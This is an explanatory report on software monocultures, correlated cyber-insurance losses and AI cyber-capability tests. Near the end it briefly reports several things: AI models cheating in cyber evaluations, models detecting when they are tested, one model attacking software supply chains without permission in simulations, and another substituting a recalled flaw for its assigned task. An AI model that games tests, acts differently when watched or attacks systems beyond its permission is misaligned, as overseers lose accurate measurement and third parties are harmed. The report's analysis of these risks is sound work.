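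The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform software because participants believed that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, though they had no data on how common each type of attack was. Rapid7's recent figures support that belief, since poorly configured accounts let in more attackers than exploits did. But the participants also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once configurations improved, so they recommended combining uniform software with automatic variation.

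Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, had his own doubts by 2010. In *Software Monoculture*, he points out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Machines with the same operating system still differed in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. He adds that variety takes money and expertise, and that one system configured by experts is safer than two run by less skilled administrators. He also argues that two products are little better than one, and that a mixed network is less secure because attackers can get in through any of its products.

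Whether this last objection holds depends on which firms use which product. Suppose there are 1,000 firms and two products. Each product has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of a flaw that lets attackers into every firm that uses it.

| Arrangement | Expected firms compromised per year | Chance that all 1,000 are compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All firms use the same product | 20 | 2% |
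| Half the firms use each product | 20 | 0.04% |
| Every firm uses both, and either flaw opens the whole firm | 39.6 | 3.96% |

Splitting the firms between two products leaves the average unchanged but makes the worst outcome 50 times less likely. Using both products inside every firm almost doubles the risk. Schneier's objection therefore holds for a single company's network, but not for a whole economy. A firm that uses both products can avoid the extra risk by separating them well enough that a break-in through one does not give access to the other.

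The example also shows why firms are unlikely to create variety on their own. Each firm in the first two rows faces the same 2 per cent risk, so it has no reason to pay extra for a less common product. Geer and colleagues likewise saw the problem as a market failure that governments would have to correct.

Uniform software also makes some defences easier. One audit of a widely used product helps all its users, whereas ten audits would be needed if those users were spread across ten products. Central management can speed up patching, as it did for PHP sites on managed hosting. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that many copies of the same program monitor themselves for attacks, so that when one copy detects an attack, it can warn the others. The warning would have to arrive before the attack does, which leaves little time against a worm as fast as Slammer.

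Some uniformity is unavoidable because computers can communicate only if they follow the same protocols. Schneider's workshop report describes every successful standard as a monoculture. A flaw in the design of a standard could affect every product that follows it, even if each product's code was written independently.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

The 0.04 per cent in the table assumes that the two products have independent flaws. Engineers once hoped to get this independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the classic test of this idea and repeats it with AI.

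In the original experiment, published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate. On a million random inputs, their programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few types of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

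Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 23 models across five AI coding systems and asked each model for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed an initial check of 200 cases. The researchers then ran these programs on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

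Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from four of the five coding systems.

The published comparison of pairs shows that 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, although only 21 programs failed at all. That is possible only if 16 programs had identical failures and two others shared a different set. Fewer than one random input in 2,000 caused a joint failure, but an attacker chooses the input, and one who knew about the mistake could have made a third of the programs fail at once.

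Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the failures, and without it the single programs would have averaged about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program.

These experiments measure wrong answers, and few wrong answers give an attacker control of a machine. The programs tested also share no code, whereas commercial products often do. A company that buys a firewall to protect its PHP website may be adding a second copy of PHP, as Palo Alto's customers found. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two products have different flaws.

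### Making each copy different automatically

Copies of a single product can also be varied, by arranging the software differently on each machine without changing what it does. The most common method is address randomisation, which puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory. An exploit that jumps to a fixed address then usually lands in the wrong place and crashes the program. According to Schneider's workshop report, such an attack typically stops after two to four instructions.

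The protection depends on the number of possible positions. Suppose an attacker makes one guess on each of 40,000 machines. If each machine uses one of 256 positions, about 156 guesses will be right. With 65,536 positions, the attacker can expect less than one success. In the first case, the wrong guesses may also crash the other 39,800 or so machines, which would harm a hospital that needs them running.

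Attackers can avoid guessing if they first learn an address, as in several of the AI-written Linux exploits and the PHP attacks. Address randomisation also doesn't stop attacks on logic flaws, which work wherever the program sits in memory.

Vendors can go further and give each customer a differently compiled build. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) argues that an attacker then has to steal and study the variant the target runs, or plant a known variant there. The PHP attacks partly support this, because differences between builds made the exploit hard to transfer. But the vendor's engineers also face a different program each time they investigate a crash.

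Another approach removes the need for secrecy. *N-Variant Systems* describes a machine that runs several variants of a program, designed so that no single attack of a given type can succeed against all of them. For example, if two variants use memory addresses that never overlap, an exploit that depends on a fixed address can work on at most one of them, and the difference in behaviour reveals the attack. The owner must pay for the computing power to run the program more than once, and the method covers only the types of attack that the variants were designed to counter.

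### When an attack pays

Criminals have had a financial reason to ignore rare software. Let F be the cost of producing an exploit, c the cost of attacking each target, p the chance that an attack succeeds and v the value of a success. An attack on N systems pays when

N × p × v > F + N × c

so N has to exceed F ÷ (p × v − c). Suppose that one attack in ten succeeds, that a success is worth $1,000 and that each attempt costs $10. The expected gain per target is then $100, or $90 after the cost of the attempt. If the exploit costs $200,000, the attacker breaks even at about 2,222 systems. If it costs $200, the attacker breaks even at about two.

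In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents bring niche and poorly maintained software within attackers' reach in this way. Their position paper does not measure whether criminals have changed targets.

The evidence that costs have fallen is stronger. Hacking contests have paid $70,000 for a Linux exploit, which would put the example's break-even point at 778 systems. OpenAI's October 2026 cost of $1,280 per exploit, which excludes salaries, would put it at 15.

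Cheap exploits also change how much protection a mix of products gives. The next table shows the attacker's profit from 10,000 exposed systems, assuming the same $90 per target and a separate exploit for each product.

| Cost of each exploit | One product on all 10,000 systems | Five products on 2,000 systems each |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $700,000 | None, since each product would bring a loss of $20,000 |
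| $200 | $899,800 | $899,000 |

The mix makes the attack unprofitable when exploits are expensive, but it costs the attacker only $800 when they are cheap. Variety still limits how many systems one exploit can hit. If attackers have found a flaw in only one of the five products, the 8,000 systems running the other four are safe from it. Variety protects less if attackers can use a new AI model to find flaws in all five products in the same month, because the losses would then happen at about the same time even though the products share no code.

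When individual machines differ, the attacker has to pay to adapt the exploit to each target, not just once for each product. Hacktron's cheapest successful adaptation of the PHP exploit cost $100. With the $10 cost of each attempt, the attacker would spend $110 per target for an expected gain of $100, and so would lose money however many systems there were. If adaptation cost $50, the expected profit would be $40 per target, and even a unique system would be worth attacking. The protection from differences between machines can therefore disappear suddenly as AI gets cheaper.

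The formula describes criminals who want money. Spies may spend far more on a single target than they could earn from it, so rare software may deter them less.

### Code written and checked by similar AI models

AI might increase variety by writing custom programs for individual users. According to an essay on Schneier on Security, this should help defenders because outside attackers will usually have no copy of the program to study. The essay adds that these programs are generally full of flaws for now, and that attackers can download any that people upload to shared libraries. Custom programs are also less varied than they appear if the models that write them make the same mistakes.

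Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed a basic check, they found that about two thirds of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. For unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, the share was 72 per cent.

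A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, 44 per cent of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The study used models weaker than those of late 2026 and left out very easy and very hard problems, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

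There is less evidence about security flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models. At least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. An attacker who knows a model's typical mistakes could look for them in programs it wrote for different companies, although each program would probably need its own exploit.

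Ghanem is most concerned about companies that use similar models to write code, review it and test it. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard. On those, the writer introduces a flaw 20 per cent of the time and the reviewer misses 80 per cent of flaws. On the easy tasks, the figures are 2 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the averages, 11 and 45 per cent, gives an estimate that 5 per cent of tasks end with an undetected flaw. The true figure is 8.1 per cent, because the reviewer misses the most flaws on the tasks where the writer introduces the most. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in people, but two copies of one model probably have more similar weaknesses than two people do.

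Ghanem proposes measuring the effect by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If a model misses 30 per cent of the flaws that a similar model wrote but only 10 per cent of the others, the ratio is 3, whereas independent failures would give 1. Nobody has yet measured this directly across writing, reviewing and testing, but researchers have measured related effects, such as models' tendency to rate their own output more favourably than people do. A study that Ghanem cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so better models may not solve the problem.

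Companies can reduce the overlap by using tools that do not rely on a language model, such as memory-error detectors, but these tools miss logic flaws. A review by a different model may also help. GPT-6 Cyber found Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had missed, though perhaps because it is newer and more capable rather than because it misses different kinds of flaws.

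## Estimating losses that strike many organisations together

Insurers and regulators need to know how many organisations one flaw could harm in the same week, and what that would cost. Past insurance claims are little help, because few attacks have hit thousands of organisations at once. Analysts therefore combine probability models, detailed hypothetical scenarios, and records of a few real disasters.

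### How correlation widens the range of outcomes

Suppose that each of N organisations has a probability p of a break-in during a year. The expected number of victims is Np, with or without a common cause. How far the actual number tends to stray from that average depends on ρ, the correlation between any two organisations. It is 0 if their fates are independent and 1 if they always suffer together. The variance of the number of victims is

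Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent organisations. The bracket adds the effect of correlation between each pair, and because there are far more pairs than organisations, even a small ρ can account for most of the variance. With 1,000 organisations, each with a 1 per cent risk, the mean is 10 whether ρ is 0 or 0.1. When ρ = 0, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 3. When ρ = 0.1, the bracket equals 100.9 and the standard deviation rises to about 32.

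When each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in (p), a correlation of 0.1 (ρ) makes joint break-ins much more likely. If one organisation suffers a break-in, the chance that a given second one does too is p + ρ(1−p), or 10.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if break-ins were independent.

Correlation also makes the usual remedy, insuring more customers, less effective. With 100,000 independent organisations instead of 1,000, the standard deviation falls from about 32 per cent of the mean to 3 per cent. With ρ = 0.1, it stays above three times the mean however many customers the insurer adds. The risk-modelling company CyberCube notes that property insurers can spread their risks geographically, since a storm in one region leaves houses elsewhere untouched. Shared software is not confined to a region, so insurers cannot spread its risks in the same way.

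### Same average, different disasters

The variance does not reveal how likely the worst outcomes are. Two standard models of joint losses show why.

The beta-binomial model draws a single break-in rate, q, each year and applies it to every organisation. Each organisation then has an independent chance q of a break-in that year. The rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The mean rate is α/(α+β) and the correlation between any two organisations' break-ins is 1/(α+β+1), so a mean of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.1 require α = 0.09 and β = 8.91. With these values, q is close to zero in most years and occasionally large. The model is easy to fit to yearly counts, but it does not include the causes of bad years.

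The common-shock model includes the flaws that cause joint losses. Attackers exploit these flaws, which arrive at a rate of λ per year, and each one compromises any given user of the affected product with probability h. If all the organisations run that product and no two flaws arrive in the same year, the mean is p = λh and the correlation is ρ = (h−p)/(1−p). For the same mean and correlation, h must be 10.9 per cent and λ about 0.092, which means one event every 11 years with about 109 victims.

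The table adds a third case, in which organisations face a small independent risk every year and, about once in 250 years, a shock that compromises half of them. All three cases have a mean of 10 victims a year and a standard deviation of about 32.

| Model for 1,000 organisations | Years without a victim | Chance of 100 or more victims in a year | Chance of 400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 65% | 2.6% | 1 in 3,500 |
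| Common shock that hits about 11% | 91% | 7.6% | Practically none |
| Independent risk plus a rare shock that hits half | Practically none | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

An insurer that could pay 300 claims would be safe in the second case but ruined about once every 250 years in the third. It could not tell the two cases apart from the mean and standard deviation alone.

Organisations run many products and libraries, so an analyst has to repeat the common-shock calculation for each one and add up the results.

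### Which quantities AI could change

The common-shock model is the more useful one for thinking about AI, because its parameters correspond to steps in an attack.

| Quantity | How AI could raise it | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate of exploited flaws | Attackers find more flaws and write exploits for more of them | Vendors find and fix flaws first |
| Time that systems stay exposed | Exploits appear sooner | Vendors and owners write, test and install patches sooner |
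| Share of users hit | Agents adapt an exploit to more setups and pursue more victims | Defenders detect and block attacks earlier |

Longer exposure increases the share of systems hit because it gives attackers more chances at each one. As the PHP data showed, the effect of a faster exploit depends on who installs the updates.

More frequent exploits and wider-reaching exploits can raise the average number of organisations compromised each year equally, but they affect the worst years differently. Suppose that an exploited flaw compromises 250 of 1,000 organisations once every 50 years on average, or five organisations a year. If such flaws arrive twice as often, 250 organisations are compromised every 25 years, whereas if each flaw reaches twice as many organisations, 500 are compromised every 50 years. Both changes raise the average to ten a year, but the first roughly doubles the variance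 and the second quadruples it. AI that adapts exploits to more targets therefore threatens an insurer's solvency more than AI that only produces more exploits of the same reach.

The simple model also assumes that flaws in different products arrive independently, but a new AI model that finds flaws in many products at once would raise their arrival rates together.

### Why correlated risks are hard to insure

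*Cyber-Insurance Revisited* (Böhme, 2005) used a common-shock model to explain why the cyber-insurance market was so small. An insurer must hold enough capital to keep its chance of ruin below a chosen limit, and it charges customers for that capital. Correlation between customers' losses raises the amount of capital it needs, and at some point the premium is so high that customers would rather bear the risk themselves.

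Böhme calculated the highest correlation at which a policy could still sell. For moderately cautious customers with a 1 per cent chance of loss, the limit was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on their income. With a 20 per cent chance of loss, it was at least 0.18. Likely losses are easier to insure in this model because customers will pay more to avoid them, so the extra cost of correlation matters less. As correlation rises, cheap policies against unlikely losses stop selling first, though Böhme considered them necessary for a mass market. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, a summary of the paper, he concluded that insurers could not cover a large part of the market.

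*A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) illustrates the effect on an insurer with 200 customers, each with a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $40 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is under $6 million and paying $100 million in a year is practically impossible. If a common event determines 30 per cent of each customer's loss probability, the insurer faces a real risk of paying that much. The 30 per cent figure is not the pairwise correlation in the variance formula, although the paper also writes it as ρ.

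Insurance could give firms a reason to choose less common software. Böhme compared a dominant product, whose users suffer correlated losses, with a rare one whose users face the same 10 per cent risk but suffer losses independently. If the correlation among the dominant product's users is 0.1, an insurer needs only 80 customers with the rare product to offer them a lower premium. If it is 0.01, the insurer needs 5,000. The advantage depends on the rare product's users suffering losses independently.

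Böhme acknowledged that his measure of dependence was unrealistic and that he had ignored policies that cover only part of a loss. Such policies can limit an insurer's exposure by capping what it pays.

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation within a firm from correlation between firms. Cybersecurity Wiki's summary gives the example of an insider attack, which may disable many machines in one firm without affecting any other. A worm raises both kinds of correlation. High correlation within a firm makes that firm more interested in insurance, while correlation between firms raises the premium.

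Böhme and Kataria also tried to estimate the correlation from data, using the beta-binomial model among others. They had no record of losses, so they used attacks on decoy machines. Böhme and colleagues report that attack activity tended to rise and fall together at 35 sensors around the world. This supports the idea of a common cause but is little help in estimating the correlation of losses, because an attack on a patched machine does no damage. For example, the many failed attempts to exploit PHP2Shell would have made the sensors look highly correlated even though few break-ins were known at the time.

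### How insurers build a scenario

Without a reliable value for ρ, insurers often estimate accumulation risk by modelling a specific disaster. They choose an event, identify the customers who depend on the affected product or service, estimate how many would be hit and for how long, and apply each policy's terms.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, 3,000 of them use the same firewall, and attackers get into 20 per cent of those 3,000. Each of the 600 victims loses $2 million. Each policy has a $250,000 deductible and pays at most $1 million, so the insurer pays $600 million and the victims bear the other $600 million. If each company pays a premium of $20,000 a year, the event costs the insurer three years of premiums from all 10,000 customers. If AI helped the attackers adapt their exploit and reach 40 per cent of the firewalls, the insurer would pay $1.2 billion.

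The second step is often the hardest, because customers may not know what their systems contain. An insurer that asked its customers in September 2026 whether they ran PHP would probably have missed many owners of Palo Alto firewalls, which contain PHP.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a much larger event, an attack on a major payments system. Lloyd's (2023) put the loss to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The total includes disruption to businesses and supply chains that rely on payments, as well as losses at the organisations under attack (Lloyd's, *Counting the economic cost*).

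The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average over three versions of the event. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the mildest would cost $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion in lost economic output across 107 countries. To reach $3.5 trillion, Lloyd's must have given the extreme version less than 10 per cent of the weight, since equal weights would give at least $6.8 trillion. A modest change in that weight would change the headline figure considerably.

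Insurers would pay only a small part of the estimated $3.5 trillion loss. Companies worldwide paid about $9.2 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023). Those premiums equal about a quarter of 1 per cent of the loss.

An older estimate deals more directly with a shared flaw. In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson tried to estimate the damage from the worst plausible worm attack on common Windows services in the United States. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, describes the calculation as crude and says it was meant to help society decide how much to spend on defence. Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gives the range as $52 billion to $103 billion, but questions how much of this would be an additional cost, since some people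 already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year.

The Lloyd's figure covers the worldwide economic effects, over five years, of losing a payments system, while Weaver and Paxson's $50 billion covers the damage that one worm could do in one country. So although the Lloyd's figure is 70 times larger, the ratio doesn't measure how much the danger grew in two decades.

### What NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update cost

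Two real events give a sense of scale, although neither involved AI. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware reached its first victims through a malicious update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread by itself through company networks and made the data on infected machines unrecoverable. Wired reported in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Wired listed losses totalling about $2.3 billion at six large companies, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. More than three quarters of the White House figure therefore consists of losses outside that list. The estimate for a single victim also depends on what is counted. Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied.

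CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate less than 1 per cent of those in use. Parametrix, a company that models losses from technology failures, put the direct cost to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

| Event | Estimate | Source | What it counts |
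|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | White House | Total damage worldwide |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $0.4–1.5 billion | CyberCube | Losses covered by cyber insurance |
| Worst-case worm | $50 billion or more | Weaver and Paxson | Damage in the United States |
| Attack on a payments system | $3.5 trillion | Lloyd’s | Lost economic output worldwide over five years |

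Dividing $5.4 billion by 8.5 million machines gives about $635 per machine, which is a poor basis for estimating losses from other events. Many of the machines belonged to smaller companies, hospitals and governments, whose losses the $5.4 billion leaves out. Losses per machine also vary, since a crashed check-in desk at an airport costs far more than a crashed office computer.

The two events differed most in how hard recovery was. CrowdStrike's update left data intact, and staff could usually repair a machine by deleting one file, though often by hand. NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their systems. An attack that combined the reach of the CrowdStrike update with the destructiveness of NotPetya would probably cost much more than either, but data from the two events don't show how much more.

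### What authorities and insurers said in 2026

Anthropic's model Mythos Preview brought AI-written exploits to the attention of financial authorities. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic for more details of the model's capabilities on behalf of the members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body he chairs that monitors risks to the financial system. Anthropic then said it would brief finance ministries and central banks on the weaknesses the model had found in the financial system's defences, according to the trade publication Verdict. The request is evidence of concern, but it does not measure how likely or how large a joint loss would be.

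Insurers are more worried about AI systems themselves, which are another kind of shared software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments. Even if the three had equal shares, they would contribute 0.21 to the concentration index.

Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention nor exclude them, which the industry calls silent coverage. Insurers have therefore not priced this exposure and cannot easily total it. An older form of silent coverage left Merck and its insurers disputing, after a cyberattack, whether a property policy covered it. Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks. Trout and colleagues recommend explicit cover for AI agents, but with exclusions for losses that insurers cannot yet handle, such as the failure of a model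 provider. They also want insurers and governments to commission scenarios for AI catastrophes.

The report estimates that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of economic output. For that to happen, the disaster would have to trigger a slowdown and insurers would have to withdraw cover suddenly. The report cites as a precedent the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Its many contributors include employees of insurers, brokers, AI developers and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and some of these organisations would profit from a larger market for AI insurance.

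Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, analyse a similar risk mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider a fleet of AI agents built on the same model and measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent of years. They prove that the expected shortfall from a shared fault cannot fall below a fixed minimum, however large the fleet grows. For example, if a fault stops every agent once in 100 years, the whole fleet fails in the worst 1 per cent of years, whether it has ten agents or ten million.

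The proof concerns the structure of the risk, not its size. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and leave it to others to match them to real data. The result also applies to ordinary software, since they treat a bad update or a poisoned component as the same kind of common shock.

Some of the stronger conclusions depend heavily on assumptions. For example, the conclusion that monitoring cannot replace prevention against irreversible harm assumes that a review cannot stop an irreversible action. That assumption does not hold where a filter can block an exploit before it does damage.

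They also show that the floor rises with fleet size if the attacker's reward grows in proportion to the fleet while the cost of the attack stays the same. In the PHP attacks, the cost stayed nearly the same as the fleet grew for identical firewalls, but not for websites.

Another of their results supports regulation. A firm that decides alone how much to spend on prevention ignores the harm its failure passes on to others, so firms together spend too little. This matches the argument for limiting software monocultures, but neither argument shows how much more firms should spend.

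### Why the largest losses are poorly known

Large joint losses are rare, so even a long period without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. After 20 years with no such loss, the annual risk could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a loss, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

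A few extreme losses raise the average cyber loss far above the typical one. Böhme and colleagues cite a study by Biener, Eling and Wirfs of 994 cyber losses between 1971 and 2009, in which the median was $1.9 million but the mean was $40.5 million. Without the largest loss, $13.3 billion, the mean would have been about $27 million. These are losses at individual organisations. Losses that strike many organisations together are even rarer and harder to average.

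Software changes faster than insurers can accumulate claims data. Zeller and Scherer list changing threats, dependence between losses, extreme losses and scarce data as the main obstacles to modelling cyber insurance. Changing threats make the shortage of data worse, because old claims describe software that owners have since replaced and attackers who had different tools. Böhme and colleagues argue that even decades of claims would not predict future attacks, and recommend using leading indicators, such as data on threats and on which systems depend on each other. Trout and colleagues would also use AI test scores to set insurance prices.

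Losses also depend on how quickly organisations recover, which luck can affect. According to Wired, NotPetya destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Without that copy, the company would have needed much longer to recover.

Organisations hit at the same time also slow each other's recovery, because they need the same specialists. Suppose that specialists can restore 50 organisations a day. If an attack hits 100 organisations, they wait one day on average and lose about 100 working days in total. If it hits 1,000, they wait ten days on average and lose about 10,000 working days, so ten times as many victims lose 100 times as much working time. Hacker and colleagues include harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses among their criteria for systemic risk,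 and a shortage of specialists is enough to cause such harm. A model that multiplies the number of victims by a fixed loss per victim will therefore underestimate losses from the largest events, even if it predicts the number of victims correctly.

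## What AI cyber evaluations say about shared software

Developers usually publish a new AI model's scores on cybersecurity tests when they release it. Trout and colleagues would use such scores to set insurance prices, and regulators could treat them as an early warning. But most scores give the share of separate tasks a model completed, whereas a joint loss depends on how many systems one exploit can compromise.

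### What counts as a success

Some tests only require a model to trigger a known flaw. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 such tasks from 188 software projects. The model receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and writes an input to trigger it. The graders run this input on the program before and after the fix to confirm that it triggers the right flaw. A successful input often just crashes the program, so a high score does not show that a model can take over a machine.

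CVE-Bench goes further by testing whether models can exploit known flaws in web applications. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed its best result as 12.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI had stopped using the test because it was saturated, meaning scores had little room left to rise, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Other tests have the model search for flaws. FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular, gives the model a goal and a current product with no planted flaw. The model may reach the goal through a known or unknown flaw. SEC-bench Pro measures how well models find 183 confirmed flaws in the programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox.

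*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It contains 898 flaws, each with an input that triggers it. From that input, the model has to build an exploit that runs code without permission and reads a secret value from the target. A second AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit instead. It divides an attack on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice, and applies this scale to 41 known flaws.

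The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on longer operations in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. AISI notes that both networks are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access to them. The ranges therefore show how far an attacker could get inside one organisation, but not how many organisations the attacker could enter.

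AISI also sets shorter tasks that test one skill at a time. It found that no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The table gives recent scores on the larger tests. Some are results OpenAI published, as reported in Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

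| Test | Score | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8% | June | Machine Heart |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5-Cyber 69.8% | June | Machine Heart |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra 86 of 226 tasks (38%) | September | Irregular |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra 42.4% | September | noze |
| ExploitBench, original flaws | GPT-6 Astra 100% | September | OpenAI |
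| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 39.0% | September | noze |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts | May | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 attempts | May | AISI |

Astra may have scored higher on ExploitBench's original flaws than on the newer set partly because it had learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from 2024 and exploited that instead. For the newer set, OpenAI chose 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The scoring may also differ. The 100 per cent score on the original flaws counts capabilities shown in any of five attempts at each flaw. The 39 per cent score on the newer set does not equal a whole number of flaws out of 20, so it probably averages several attempts or includes partial credit. The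 39 per cent score is the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar flaws, although it covers only one program.

Scores also depend on the time and computing power allowed. In May, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 13 per cent, with one two-hour attempt at each. In June, Machine Heart reported a score of 26 per cent for the same model, probably because OpenAI allowed it more computation. AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

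Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, so the published scores show what someone with unrestricted access could do. OpenAI's standard filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 when Wang and colleagues left them on.

### Every task counts the same

ExploitGym gives the same credit for exploiting the Linux kernel as for exploiting a little-used library. CyberGym and FrontierCyber also report the share of tasks solved, and ExploitBench gives its 41 flaws equal weight in its average. Lee and Brumley chose V8 partly because it is so widely used, but they don't factor how widely software is used into the score.

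A program's weight in ExploitGym depends on how many suitable flaws the researchers could collect for it, not on how many people use it. V8 and the Linux kernel account for 378 of the 898 tasks, or 42 per cent. The other 520 come from 161 projects, an average of about three each.

Weighting the tasks differently could change which model looks more dangerous. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, but GPT-5.5 solved more of the kernel tasks, 22 against 12. Kernel tasks make up 21 per cent of the test. If they counted for more than about 56 per cent of the score, GPT-5.5 would score higher. An analyst worried about Linux servers might give them that much weight. But these kernel exploits only help an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, so the size of the installed base alone would also be a poor weight.

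Market shares are available for some products. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find flaws in mobile software, cites August 2026 figures of 67.6 per cent for Android and 32.4 per cent for iOS. A model that exploited 10 per cent of Android flaws and 40 per cent of iOS flaws would score 25 per cent if the two platforms were weighted equally, but about 20 per cent if they were weighted by market share. BountyBench, another test, measures results in dollars, which helps distinguish valuable flaws from trivial ones, but a flaw's dollar value does not measure how many machines have it.

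One AISI evaluation is more directly relevant to shared software. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The finding does not show how many of a supplier's customers such attacks would affect.

### Why one success can be enough

A low average score is less reassuring when many targets run the same software, because an attacker who finds one working exploit can reuse it. With a 2 per cent success rate, one attempt on each of 100 targets running different software would produce about two victims. If all 100 run the same software, one success may be enough to compromise them all.

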